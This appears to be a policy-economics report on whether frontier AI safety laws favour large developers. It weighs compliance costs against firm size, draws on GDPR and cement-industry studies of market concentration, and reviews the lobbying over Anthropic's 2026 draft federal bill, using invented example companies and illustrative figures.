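Some compliance costs are fixed per company, so a company pays the same whether it has one model or twenty. Others are fixed per model, regardless of how many people use it. Frontier AI laws impose both kinds, along with some costs that grow with the number of users.

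| Duty | Work needed at any size | What makes the cost grow | Mainly fixed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Choosing risk thresholds, writing and reviewing the document | New kinds of risk | Yes, per company |
| Model report | Describing the model; for large developers, summarizing risk assessments | Each new or substantially changed model | Yes, per model |
| Incident reporting | A contact point and someone on call | Users, and the number of incidents | No |
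| Independent audit | Teaching the auditor how the company works | Number of models and complexity of procedures | Mostly |
| Security program | Access controls, monitoring, specialist staff | Staff, data centers and the strength of likely attackers | Partly |

The New York law requires a large developer to review and update its framework every year, Davis Polk notes. This takes perhaps a few months' work for a handful of people, however many customers the company has. SB 53 requires a transparency report for each new or substantially modified frontier model, ZwillGen explains, so a company that releases ten such models a year writes ten reports. The reports cost little to write, but testing a model well enough to have something to report is expensive. California dropped SB 1047's requirement to disclose testing, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

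Of the compliance duties, incident reporting suits small developers best because a company with few users has few incidents. The company still needs someone who can recognize a reportable incident and meet a 72-hour deadline.

Security costs are the hardest to estimate. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes five levels of protection for model weights defined by the research organization RAND. In 2024 no company reached the third level, at which it could probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. The highest levels are meant to resist governments. A law that required every developer to meet them would impose a very large fixed cost, because a spy agency that wants a model's weights is as dangerous to a startup as to Google. If a law only required developers to describe their security, complying would cost little more than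 writing the description.

How much a developer must add to comply depends on what it already does. Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, compared a draft of the European code with what leading AI companies already did or had promised to do. A startup that has done none of this has to hire people, so its compliance costs can be higher than a large developer's even in absolute terms. The usual assumption that every developer pays the same fixed cost may therefore understate how much uniform rules disadvantage startups.

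### One bill at three sizes

In an illustrative case, the full set of duties costs $3 million a year: $400,000 for the framework, $600,000 for testing and reporting on models, $200,000 for incident reporting, $800,000 for an audit and $1 million for extra security. The lighter duties that the states impose on smaller frontier developers might cost $150,000. These amounts are invented but plausible given the forecasts above.

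| Illustrative yearly bill | Revenue of $10 million | Revenue of $500 million | Revenue of $20 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light duties, $150,000 | 1.5% | 0.03% | 0.00075% |
| Full duties, $3 million | 30% | 0.6% | 0.015% |

In practice, the largest developer would pay more than the others because it has more models, more incidents and more data centers to protect. But even a bill ten times as high, $30 million, would be only 0.15 percent of its revenue. The burden at the states' threshold of $500 million is also small. On these numbers, a legislature that wanted to keep the cost of the full duties below 3 percent of revenue could set the threshold at $100 million.

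Revenue is a poor guide, though, to what a startup like the invented Alder can afford. A $3 million compliance bill is 75 percent of Alder's yearly revenue but only 0.75 percent of the $400 million it spends each year. Its investors are paying for a chance at a very large business, and they would be very unlikely to refuse $3 million for compliance after approving $400 million in spending.

### What else keeps developers out

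The Future Society estimated that building a model with 10^26 FLOP would take an investment of about €2 billion at 2023 prices, 97 percent of it for chips and other hardware. Computing has since become cheaper, but the amount used to train frontier models has grown faster than its price has fallen. Epoch AI estimates that frontier training costs rise 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, if a frontier training run costs $100 million today, one two years later would cost over $1.2 billion. A $3 million compliance bill is about 0.0075 percent of the nearly $40 billion a year that Anthropic spends on compute and infrastructure.

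In 2024, Belfield expected compliance to be a small fraction of development costs. He thought that if trends continued, frontier training runs would soon cost billions of dollars, and then tens of billions. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP, which he considered possible by 2030, would take hundreds of billions in cumulative investment. He argued that no academic group, open-source project or startup could raise that much. xAI's quick rise suggests that a young company with very rich backers can at least reach today's compute thresholds, but there are few such companies.

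The frontier was concentrated before any of these laws applied. In December 2023, The Future Society counted only six private companies with models above 10^24 FLOP. Ball and Ramakrishnan's more recent estimate for the United States is five to ten companies with frontier systems. A market split equally among five companies would have an HHI of 2,000, above the 1,800 mark for a highly concentrated market. Split equally among ten, it would have an HHI of 1,000. Actual shares are unequal, which raises the index, but many customers can use cheaper models from behind the frontier, which lowers it. Company counts are not enough to determine how concentrated the market is, but they show that capital costs had already limited the number of competitors.

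Compliance could still decide whether some developers enter the market:

- The full bill would take all $3 million of revenue at Corvid, the invented fine-tuning company. If a law covered fine-tuners, companies like Corvid would close or move to models outside the law.
- At Elmet, the invented research institute, the bill would be 5 percent of the $60 million budget, which might persuade it to train a slightly smaller model.
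- A startup with a small, specialized model would be in a similar position under a law with no compute threshold. It might have to pay for expert tests that cost more than the training did.

The compliance cost is a nuisance for Alder and hardly noticeable for an established frontier developer. The risk of shutting out competitors comes mainly from laws that apply below the compute thresholds, or from thresholds that stay fixed while computing gets cheaper.

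Renda and colleagues point out that they did not estimate the cost of entering the market late. For Alder, which spends about $33 million a month, that cost could exceed ten years of compliance bills if testing holds up its only product for a month. An established developer can keep selling its previous model in the meantime. How much delay a law causes depends on whether the developer can test while it finishes the model and whether it must wait for approval.

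### Cheaper compliance

AI tools should reduce some of these costs, perhaps soon. Marino and Lane propose software with an "Inspector" that would continually check whether an AI system meets the law and a "Mechanic" that would fix any problems, for example by removing faulty training data. They argue that cheaper compliance would remove a barrier to entry and encourage competition. Their paper describes a design, not a working product, and they acknowledge that parts of it depend on unsolved problems, such as how to reliably verify information from outside suppliers without direct access to it. A tool that wrongly passes an unsafe system would also be worse than a slow human check.

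Drafting is the easier part to automate. A language model can turn test results into a report, compare a framework with the statute and sort through user complaints. If such tools halved every part of the $3 million compliance cost except the audit and security, the total would fall to $2.4 million. The $600,000 saving would be the same for a startup as for Google, but it would matter much more to the startup.

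Sharing auditors could save about as much. Suppose an auditor spends $3.5 million a year on experts and test equipment, plus $100,000 on each client. With five clients, it has to charge each one $800,000 to break even. With 35, it can charge $200,000, which would bring the bill down to $1.8 million. Participants in Renda and colleagues' workshop similarly suggested that small firms could run their quality systems on a common platform. Others mentioned Singapore, which subsidizes testing for small firms.

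There may not be enough auditors at first. Renda and colleagues found qualified European certification bodies "in extremely short supply" and warned that their start-up costs could make the first few years much more expensive. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, concludes that California needs a stronger system of outside evaluation. Exempting smaller developers from audits eases the shortage but leaves each auditor with fewer clients to share its fixed costs. As a result, a startup that later crosses the threshold may pay close to $800,000 instead of $200,000.

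## Whether uniform rules have concentrated markets

A rule's effect on competition also depends on how customers and rivals respond to it, which estimates of compliance costs can't capture. The best evidence comes from regulations that covered firms of almost every size and that economists have had time to study. The main example is Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018. The effect of the 1990 US Clean Air Act amendments on cement makers shows what can happen in an industry with few competitors.

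### A privacy law for firms of every size

The GDPR covers organizations of any size that handle personal data in the EU, as well as organizations elsewhere that offer goods or services to people in the EU. It affects more than 20 million firms, according to slides by the economist Jiménez Hernández. A firm needs a legal basis for using personal data, such as the person's consent. It must also protect the data, answer requests to see or delete it, and report breaches. Fines can reach €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher.

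Article 30 of the GDPR excuses organizations with fewer than 250 employees from keeping records of how they process data, unless the processing is more than occasional, involves sensitive data or creates risks for the people concerned. Any firm with a payroll processes personal data regularly, so the exemption gives small firms little relief.

*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) cites surveys that put the cost of complying with the GDPR at $1.7 million for small and medium-sized businesses and $70 million for large ones. That would be 3.4 percent of revenue for a firm with $50 million in sales and 0.7 percent for one with $10 billion. Buckley, Caulfield and Becker interviewed 14 executives in Britain and Ireland for *It may be a pain in the backside but* (2021). The researchers found that small businesses considered the law excessive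 and overwhelming, and recommended a version better suited to smaller firms.

### Websites and their vendors

Most commercial websites rely on outside vendors to sell advertising, count visitors or host videos. For *Privacy & market concentration* (2022), Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg recorded which vendors about 27,000 popular websites used. They scanned the sites 14 times between May and December 2018, with a browser that appeared to be in France. One week after enforcement began, the average site used 12.4 vendors, down 15 percent from 14.5.

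Websites were more likely to keep the largest vendors, so concentration rose by 17 percent. The researchers couldn't see prices or revenue, so they measured a vendor's market share as its share of all the links between websites and vendors.

| Type of vendor | HHI before the GDPR | One week after | 27 weeks after |
|---|---|---|---|
| All vendors | 146 | 171 | 146 |
| Advertising | 348 | 436 | 367 |
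| Hosting | 1,892 | 1,936 | 1,862 |
| Audience measurement | 4,116 | 4,355 | 4,093 |
| Social media | 4,251 | 4,412 | 4,103 |

By the end of 2018 the overall increase in concentration had disappeared, but advertising, which regulators had criticized most, was still about 6 percent more concentrated than before.

Google and Facebook account for the entire short-run increase in concentration. Google's share of the links rose from 28.8 to 31.9 percent and Facebook's from 3.4 to 3.6 percent. Among the remaining vendors, the HHI fell from 46 to 43. Sites that used both Google's advertising service and a competitor's, and dropped one of them, kept Google's 98.9 percent of the time. The market shrank overall, and both companies lost customers even as their shares grew. The proportion of sites using Google Analytics, for example, fell from 78.3 to 72.0 percent.

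The overall HHI is low partly because it counts each of Google's services as a separate vendor. If Google counted as one company, it alone would contribute 829 points (28.8²) before the GDPR and 1,018 points (31.9²) a week after it took effect. The market was much more concentrated than the HHI of 146 suggests, and concentration rose by more points.

Johnson and colleagues had no control group, because the GDPR also changed how websites outside Europe behaved. The short-run result is still convincing, since three-quarters of the drop in vendors happened within days of the deadline. The recovery is harder to interpret. Vendor use had grown by about 6 percent in the year before the GDPR, so the return to the old level could mean that the law's effect wore off, or that it lasted but was hidden by ordinary growth. Regulators also issued no fines in this industry until the end of 2020, and some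 websites may have gone back to their old vendors once they saw that nobody was enforcing the law.

*European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data*, a larger study by Batikas, Bechtold and colleagues, followed more than 110,000 websites for 18 months. It also found that concentration rose and that most vendors lost market share. Even websites with audiences outside Europe, which the GDPR did not bind, cut their connections to vendors.

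### The missing apps

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the apps disappeared around the time the GDPR took effect, and the number of new apps per quarter fell by 47 percent. In a survey of 650 German developers, one in seven said they had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one.

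The apps that left had only about 3.3 percent of usage, so their departure would have done little to concentrate the market. If their users had moved to the remaining apps in proportion to those apps' popularity, each remaining app's share would have grown by about 3.4 percent and the HHI by about 7 percent.

The fall in new apps could matter more, because developers can't tell in advance which apps will succeed. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40 percent, almost as much as the number of new apps overall. If the GDPR had discouraged only apps with poor prospects, the number of successful ones would hardly have changed. Janßen and colleagues estimate that in the long run consumers would get about a third less value from apps.

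Other researchers dispute how much of this the GDPR caused. In a reply published by the University of Oxford (2022), Kollnig and Binns point out that Google first removed outdated apps from its store in 2018. Almost 117,000 apps disappeared on one day in late March, two months before the GDPR took effect. Apple's store, which had always removed outdated apps, lost only about a tenth of its apps over the following quarters, about the same as before the law.

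This is a strong objection to the figure for exits. Janßen and colleagues reply in effect that apps requesting sensitive permissions, such as access to a user's location, left almost twice as often as other apps (29.7 against 15.6 percent within a quarter). But Google was also removing apps that collected sensitive data without a privacy policy, which could have produced the same pattern. Exit rates by country don't settle the question either. In the following year, 42 percent of apps from EU developers left the store, compared with 38 to 50 percent of those from six other countries, including Japan and India.

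The figure for new apps is more reliable, because the number of new apps also fell by about half in Apple's store, where Google's policies had no effect. But the number was already falling in both stores before May 2018. Developers may have been preparing for the law, which Europe had adopted two years earlier, or the app boom may have been ending anyway. Without an unaffected region for comparison, researchers can't be sure of the cause.

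As in Kaplow's model, one purpose of a rule may also be to remove some harmful products. The share of new apps that requested a sensitive permission fell from about 50 percent before the GDPR to about 44 percent afterward, though it was already falling before the rule.

### Storage, costs and profits

Demirer and colleagues had a better comparison group. They used seven years of records from a large cloud-computing provider to compare companies operating only in the EU with similar companies operating only in the United States. Two years after the GDPR took effect, the European companies were storing 26 percent less data and using 15 percent less computation than the American ones.

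From these responses the researchers inferred how much the law had raised the cost of using data. They estimated that companies can't easily replace data with computation. When a company nevertheless shifts from one to the other and market prices don't explain it, they attribute the shift to a hidden regulatory cost. On average this cost was equivalent to a 22 percent increase in the price of data and was smaller for larger companies.

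Because data is a small part of most companies' spending, total production costs rose much less, by about 0.6 percent in software, 0.2 percent in other services and 0.1 percent in manufacturing. The study covers only variable costs and excludes multinational companies, so it misses much of the expected advantage of size. But the variable cost per unit also seems to have been lower for large firms, an advantage that Bradford's formula leaves out.

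A 0.6 percent cost increase can still take a sizable part of a thin profit margin. Frey and Presidente estimated in a 2022 working paper that the GDPR reduced profits by about 8 percent and sales by about 2 percent at companies exposed to it. The drop in profits was almost twice as large at small technology companies, while large technology companies were relatively unaffected. Of the GDPR studies, this one most directly supports the claim that uniform rules favor large firms.

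### Website visits by size

In *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Usage*, Miller, Skiera and Schmitt (2024) found that the damage from the GDPR did not shrink steadily from the smallest firms to the largest, as it should have if the law favored size at every level. They studied visits to 6,387 popular websites in 24 industries and 13 countries. For each group of visitors the GDPR covered, they estimated what traffic would have been without the law, using similar websites and visitors it did not cover.

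Visits were 4.9 percent lower than this estimate after three months and 10 percent lower after 18 months. The smallest tenth of websites lost 21.5 percent of their visits. The next four tenths lost 5.8 to 7.3 percent, but the largest tenth lost 9 percent. Almost a quarter of the websites gained visits.

Miller and colleagues suggest that public scrutiny fell mainly on the best-known data collectors, which would explain why the largest websites did worse than some much smaller ones. They see the heavy losses among the smallest websites as consistent with rising concentration. But those websites hardly affect the HHI, and these figures alone don't show that traffic became more concentrated.

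Some of the measured drop in visits may not be real. Goldberg explains in *Balancing Act* that the GDPR can reduce the traffic a website records as well as the traffic it receives. A visitor who refuses tracking may still use the site without appearing in its statistics. Miller and colleagues checked their results against data that didn't depend on consent and found a similar decline.

The effects in the two website studies also differ in timing. Vendor concentration jumped in the first week, but the increase then faded, while the loss of visits grew as regulators began to impose fines. A study that ends after six months, like that of Johnson and colleagues, could therefore miss later effects on competition in either direction.

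### How the advantage arises

Johnson and Shriver's *Data minimization & concentration* describes three ways a privacy law could favor large firms: consent, the choices of business customers, and economies of scale in compliance. These mechanisms apply to AI developers to different degrees.

The usual concern about fixed costs is that larger companies can spread them over more sales. That could explain why the smallest websites and technology companies did worst, but not why vendor concentration jumped within a week, too soon for compliance costs to have driven many vendors out of business. Among AI developers, these costs threaten a small fine-tuning company like Corvid far more than a well-funded startup like Alder.

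Johnson and colleagues found little sign that consent favored large firms. The HHI rose by 25 points both among sites that used a consent tool and among sites that didn't. Consent could favor large firms because people may be readier to share data with a company they recognize, and because a website that has to list its vendors might keep only the familiar names. Frontier AI laws don't require a developer to get each user's consent, so this explanation has almost no relevance to them.

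The explanation that best fits the vendor study is how business customers choose vendors. A website that shares visitors' data with a careless vendor risks a fine itself, so it has reason to choose the vendor that looks safest. Large vendors may also have better products, and the study can't fully separate the two explanations. However, concentration rose by 19 percent among vendors that probably used personal data and by only 6 percent among the others. There would be less reason to expect that difference if better products were the whole explanation.

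A bank choosing an AI model could behave the same way. Its legal incentive is weaker, because the American frontier laws penalize the developer, not the customer. But the bank's compliance department may still prefer a supplier with a published safety framework and a clean audit, and the Illinois law requires only large frontier developers to produce both.

An exemption could then favor large developers too. If every developer had to pass the same audit, a startup would have the same evidence of safety to show customers as Google. Some of the companies that Buckley and colleagues studied used GDPR compliance as a sign that they were trustworthy. An exempt startup can still pay for an audit voluntarily, and it will do so if the extra sales are worth more than the audit costs. The exemption is therefore more attractive to the startup than a uniform duty, unless customers give more weight to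 a legally required audit than to a voluntary one.

The way a law calculates fines can also reduce competition. Websites with a small share of European visitors cut about twice as many vendors as those with mostly European visitors. Johnson and colleagues suspect this is because GDPR fines depend on worldwide revenue, so a site with few European visitors risks a large fine for the sake of a small part of its business. The European AI Act's fines create the same incentive. A developer that earns 2 percent of its revenue in Europe could face a fine of 3 percent of its total revenue, so it might prefer to leave. The European market would then have fewer suppliers, even if none had closed.

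The GDPR also restricted the use of personal data, the main input of the advertising business, a point that critics who compare it with AI safety rules tend to leave out. Sharing personal data became riskier for every vendor, but a company like Google depends less on data from others because it has many services of its own. Frontier AI laws require documents, tests and security, but they don't limit how many chips or how much data a developer can use. Their effect on concentration should therefore be smaller than the GDPR's, other things being equal.

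### Cement and the cost of entry

The cement industry is closer to frontier AI in that plants are expensive and few companies compete in each market. Ryan (2012), in *The Costs of Environmental Regulation in a Concentrated Industry*, studied how the 1990 Clean Air Act amendments affected American makers of Portland cement, the ordinary kind used in concrete. Regulators usually ask engineers to estimate what a rule will cost existing plants. Ryan argued that in such an industry, these estimates miss the rule's effect on companies that might have built new plants.

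A company's cost of entering a market rarely appears in public records, so Ryan inferred it from cement makers' behavior. He first estimated how they decided when to enter, leave or expand, given demand and their rivals' capacity. He then looked for the costs that would make those decisions profitable. If a market offers large profits and nobody enters, the cost of entry must be high.

Suppose, for example, that companies considering a new plant each expect $100 million in future profits, and that their entry costs are spread evenly between $50 million and $150 million. Half of them will enter. If only a quarter enter after a new rule takes effect, and expected profits haven't changed, the range of entry costs must have moved up to between $75 million and $175 million, which means the rule has added $25 million to the cost of entry. Economists call such a cost sunk if the company can't get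 the money back by leaving.

Ryan found that the amendments significantly increased the sunk cost of entry. As a result, cement buyers and producers together lost between $810 million and $3.2 billion. This figure doesn't include the health benefits of cleaner air, so it doesn't show that the amendments did more harm than good.

He also found that existing companies gain overall because they face fewer new competitors, although the usual kind of analysis shows a loss because it counts only their compliance costs. The table illustrates this with an invented market in which each company can produce cement for $20 a ton, and the price starts at $100 a ton and falls by $1 for every million tons sold. Each company chooses its own output to maximize its profit, and the rule costs each one $30 million a year.

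| | Five companies, no rule | Five companies, with the rule | Four companies, with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per ton | $33.33 | $33.33 | $36.00 |
| Yearly profit per company | $178 million | $148 million | $226 million |
| Yearly benefit to buyers | $2,222 million | $2,222 million | $2,048 million |

An engineer's estimate compares the first two columns, and each company seems to lose $30 million. But if the rule keeps the fifth company from ever building its plant, the right comparison is with the last column, where the other four each gain $48 million a year and their customers lose $174 million.

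### From many firms to a handful

The GDPR studies cover thousands of websites and millions of apps, and losing any one of them made almost no difference to competition. Losing one frontier AI developer would matter far more. If five developers with equal shares became four, the HHI would rise from 2,000 to 2,500, an increase 20 times as large as the one Johnson and colleagues measured across all vendors. But compliance costs are much less likely to close a frontier developer than the maker of an app that earns almost nothing.

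The cement industry is the better guide to market entry, though the comparison with AI has limits. Cement is much the same whoever makes it and is expensive to transport, so buyers depend on nearby plants. AI developers sell worldwide, so their customers have more alternatives. The cement industry also changes slowly, while xAI carried out the largest known training run about two years after its founding.

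The size of the added cost matters most. Alder has spent $1.2 billion to enter the market. Suppose similar companies face entry costs spread evenly between $600 million and $1.8 billion, and each can expect $1.2 billion in profits. Half of them would enter. Three years of compliance at the illustrative $3 million a year would add $9 million to each company's costs and reduce the share that enter from 50 percent to just over 49 percent. A rule that delayed each company's first model by six months would add about $200 million at Alder's rate of spending, and only a third of the companies would enter.

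## Whether large developers shape the rules to their advantage

Ryan found that existing cement makers can gain from a rule that costs them money, because it keeps new competitors out. Large AI developers might therefore lobby for safety rules in order to burden smaller ones, a form of regulatory capture, in which rules serve the firms they regulate. In 2026 critics accused Anthropic of this after it gave members of Congress a draft AI safety bill.

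### Raising rivals' costs

*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) explains how a company can gain by raising its competitors' costs. A company that attacks its competitors by cutting prices loses money first and may never recover it. If it can raise their costs instead, they have to charge more or produce less, so it can raise its own price at once and gain even if none of them closes. A large company is sure to gain if the price it can get for its current output rises by more than its own average cost.

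In a case that reached the US Supreme Court in 1965, a small coal company accused large ones of agreeing with the miners' union on wages that small mines couldn't afford. The large mines used more machinery and less labor per ton, so the same wage increase added less to their costs.

Suppose a large AI developer has 10 million customers and annual costs of $12 per customer. Five small rivals each have 1 million customers and annual costs of $20 per customer. All six firms charge $20 a year, so the small firms break even and the large one earns $80 million. A new rule costs every firm $2 million a year, which is $2 per customer for a small firm and 20 cents for the large one. The small firms must now charge $22 to break even. If the large firm also charges $22 and keeps its customers, its profit rises to $98 million. It would still earn more than before the rule if it lost less than 18 percent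 of them.

If the law exempts the small firms, the price stays at $20 and the large firm's profit falls to $78 million. An incumbent seeking an advantage over smaller rivals should therefore favor a low threshold or no threshold.

The incentive is probably much weaker at the AI frontier than in this example. Even for a developer at the states' revenue threshold, the illustrative $3 million compliance bill is too small to change prices much. Cheap open-weight models, many of them Chinese, also limit what American developers can charge, and an American law may not raise costs at all for the developers of those models.

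### Anthropic's proposed thresholds

Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (July 2025) proposed transparency rules for only the largest developers. The company's example cutoffs were annual revenue of around $100 million, or research or capital spending of around $1 billion a year. It also listed computing power as a possible test, without giving a figure, and asked startups where the thresholds should be. When it endorsed SB 53 that September, Anthropic called the bill's threshold of 10^26 FLOP "an acceptable starting point" but warned that it might miss some powerful models.

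The Advanced AI Framework that Anthropic (2026) proposed in June would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Its revenue cutoff is five times the one in the 2025 examples, and capital spending no longer counts. Its compute threshold is a tenth of the one in the state laws. A government agency would review the criteria at least once a year. Anthropic expects that a capability threshold may make sense later if dangerous models come to need less compute.

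The table applies these tests to the report's invented developers. It assumes that Brunel has trained a new model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP.

| Developer | Upper tier of the state laws | Anthropic's framework | 10^25 FLOP with no financial test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder, a startup spending $400 million a year | Exempt | Exempt | Covered |
| Brunel, a rich corporation with a mid-sized model | Exempt | Covered | Covered |
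| Corvid, a small fine-tuning company | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| Dunmore, a leading AI company | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Elmet, a research institute with a $60 million budget | Exempt | Exempt | Covered |

The lower compute threshold adds Brunel, which can easily afford to comply. Alder would have no duties under the framework, although its model used 20 times the threshold amount of compute. The state laws, by contrast, require Alder to publish a short report. This suggests that Anthropic is not trying to burden startups.

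陈 (2026), in *一份秘密草案背后，AI巨头的野心藏不住了*, a Chinese commentary on the proposal, counts five companies that meet both tests: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. Nvidia probably meets them too. Its open-weight model Nemotron-4 340B, released in 2024, has 340 billion parameters and was trained on about 9 trillion tokens, which took about 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and Nvidia spends far more than $1 billion a year on research. 陈 also argues that incumbents can adapt most cheaply, while latecomers must pay a very high cost to enter. But a latecomer wouldn't have to pay that cost until it had $500 million of AI revenue or a $1 billion research budget.

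### The draft bill and the startup objection

Politico published the draft bill on 16 October 2026. The next day David Sacks, a venture investor and President Trump's former AI adviser, wrote that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He thought some of its ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that he argued on 30 November that richer laboratories could absorb the costs more easily than small companies and independent developers. The article puts the leading models at about 10^27 FLOP, 100 times the proposed threshold.

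Sacks is right that 10^25 FLOP is far below the frontier. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs grows fivefold a year, which implies that they passed that level about three years ago. If a run of 10^26 FLOP costs $100 million, one of 10^25 costs about $10 million, and a $3 million compliance bill would add 30 percent to that cost. A law that used only this threshold would cover many startups, and more each year as computing got cheaper.

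The objection is much weaker under Anthropic's financial test. The same $3 million would be at most 0.6 percent of revenue for a company covered because of its sales, and at most 0.3 percent of research spending for one covered because of its research. Some successful software companies may eventually pass both the compute and revenue thresholds, but they will no longer be small by then.

The draft may not have kept this two-part test. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, described the draft as "a translation of [the June framework's] ideas into legislative language" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). 陈 assumes that the test carried over, but takes it from the framework, not the draft. Neither account of Sacks's remarks mentions a financial test or quotes the draft's definition of a covered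 developer.

The draft also didn't follow the framework exactly. For example, the framework called for published standards for outside evaluators, and the draft had none. But the draft probably kept the test. Dropping it would have reversed a position Anthropic had held since 2025, and Cimino, in replying to critics, did not treat coverage as one of the main points in dispute. If the draft did drop the test, Sacks's objection is a good one.

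*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks would rather rely on product liability than on a system of government approval. Liability rules formally apply to developers of every size, but they are a lighter burden on a startup that couldn't pay for the damage from a disaster. Sacks's preference therefore suits the interests of startup investors, just as Anthropic's critics say its proposals suit its own.

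### The objection that the bill was too weak

Safety advocates, by contrast, criticized the same draft as too weak. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) compared it with the FRONTIER Act. Both would require outside evaluators, but the FRONTIER Act would license them, while Anthropic's draft would let them certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organization, expected evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least demanding audits.

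The draft would also have made it hard for the government to stop a dangerous model. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the government could have blocked a model only if its risk was foreseeable and imminent, and threatened as much harm as California's definition of catastrophic risk requires. The risk also had to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have had to persuade a federal court, which would have weighed the harm a blocking order might do to the developer, its users and the public. Hashim reports that Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, complained that the draft did not tell the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model available.

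The draft would have preempted the California, New York and Illinois laws, and Hashim says it would also have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Under the draft, Commerce could never have set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. Hashim said the draft had better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, escaped models and automated AI research, but he thought Anthropic's business interests had outweighed its safety concerns.

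Weak audits and limits on blocking models serve a different kind of self-interest from raising rivals' costs, because they reduce costs for every covered developer, including Anthropic. A company that wanted to burden its competitors would prefer expensive, licensed auditors to cheap ones. Preemption also benefits large developers most, because the states exempt smaller ones from their heaviest duties.

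Both objections could apply to the same law if it covered too many companies and required too little of them, as with the very light duty in the Productivity Commission's example, which still cost small firms money but brought little benefit. Correcting such a law would take both a higher threshold, or a financial test if it had none, and stronger duties for the companies still covered.

### Amodei's response

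Cimino said in October that Anthropic would revise the preemption language. Amodei gave a longer account on 7 December, after Bullock wrote that the company's leaders said sensible things about legislation but now had to be judged by their actions. *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that, according to Amodei, some congressional offices had asked for the text and his team had gone beyond its task by writing a complete document. He conceded that the preemption language was too broad and said he had not read the draft.

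According to 华尔街见闻's *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026), a Chinese news report on the post, he did not read the text because he did not regard it as a serious attempt to pass a bill. That may be true, but members of Congress could reasonably have taken the text as a statement of what Anthropic wanted. Mowshowitz had similarly argued in October that a company that circulates a bill shows which compromises it would accept.

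Amodei also described lobbying for laws stronger than SB 53 in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts, and claimed a key role in the Illinois law. The Illinois audits apply only to large developers, so Anthropic was helping impose a burden on itself that smaller rivals would escape. The theory predicts the opposite for a company trying to hold startups back. The audits could still put pressure on large rivals that are less prepared for them.

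Amodei's account of SB 1047 is another test of the theory that large developers favor rules that hurt smaller rivals. The 2024 bill had no revenue threshold, so large developers looking for an advantage over startups should have liked it. Amodei recalls that all the big companies intensely disliked it, and that he thought a veto almost certain unless at least one of them was neutral. He has an interest in the matter, but OpenAI, Google and Meta did publicly oppose the bill, so the lack of an exemption for startups was not enough to win them over. Their opposition is still consistent with the theory, because a large firm gains only if a rule hurts its rivals enough to make up for its own costs, and SB 1047's duties and penalties were heavy.

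### Other companies and investors

OpenAI published its own federal blueprint in June 2026, which proposed writing the substance of SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law into federal law and then preempting the states, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). If Congress copied the state thresholds too, this would suit OpenAI well, because it would have duties it mostly has to meet anyway, under one law instead of several, and would no longer risk stricter state laws. But the state revenue test would exempt a new laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and no sales, and such a laboratory is a more serious competitor to OpenAI than most startups are. Anthropic's alternative test of research spending would cover that laboratory once it spent $1 billion a year.

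Andreessen Horowitz's investments may help explain why it prefers thresholds based on revenue to ones based on compute or training cost. The firm has backed Safe Superintelligence, a laboratory that raised $1 billion in 2024 before it had a product, and a revenue threshold would exempt such a company.

Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, which is consistent with wanting to avoid costs but doesn't show which threshold either would choose. Neither would gain much from a higher revenue cutoff, since both earn far more than any figure a legislature is likely to adopt. Meta had another reason to object, because it was releasing its main models with open weights at the time and argued that the bill would discourage such releases.

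Open-weight developers have mixed interests because they differ greatly in size. An independent developer that gives its models away may have little revenue and so benefit from a revenue test, but Nvidia, which also releases open models, would not. 华尔街见闻 reports that after Amodei's December post, some critics accused him of wanting strict rules to suppress open models that threaten Anthropic's business. Anthropic's thresholds give this accusation little support, since they apply equally to open and closed models and exempt developers without much money.

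Two provisions in Anthropic's framework would benefit the company commercially, though both have a plausible safety reason. The first would let the government act against a model that poses a significant risk of catastrophe even with its safeguards. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards, so the government might block it while allowing an equally capable closed one. The second would create channels for reporting distillation attacks, in which someone trains a model on another's outputs without permission. This would mainly help companies with closed models worth copying.

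Lobbying over SB 53 seems to have raised the threshold. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) recorded that, to address opponents' concerns, lawmakers had increased the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, dropped independent audits and removed the attorney general's power to adjust a definition by regulation. Dropping the audits saved large developers money, but the higher threshold could help only smaller ones.

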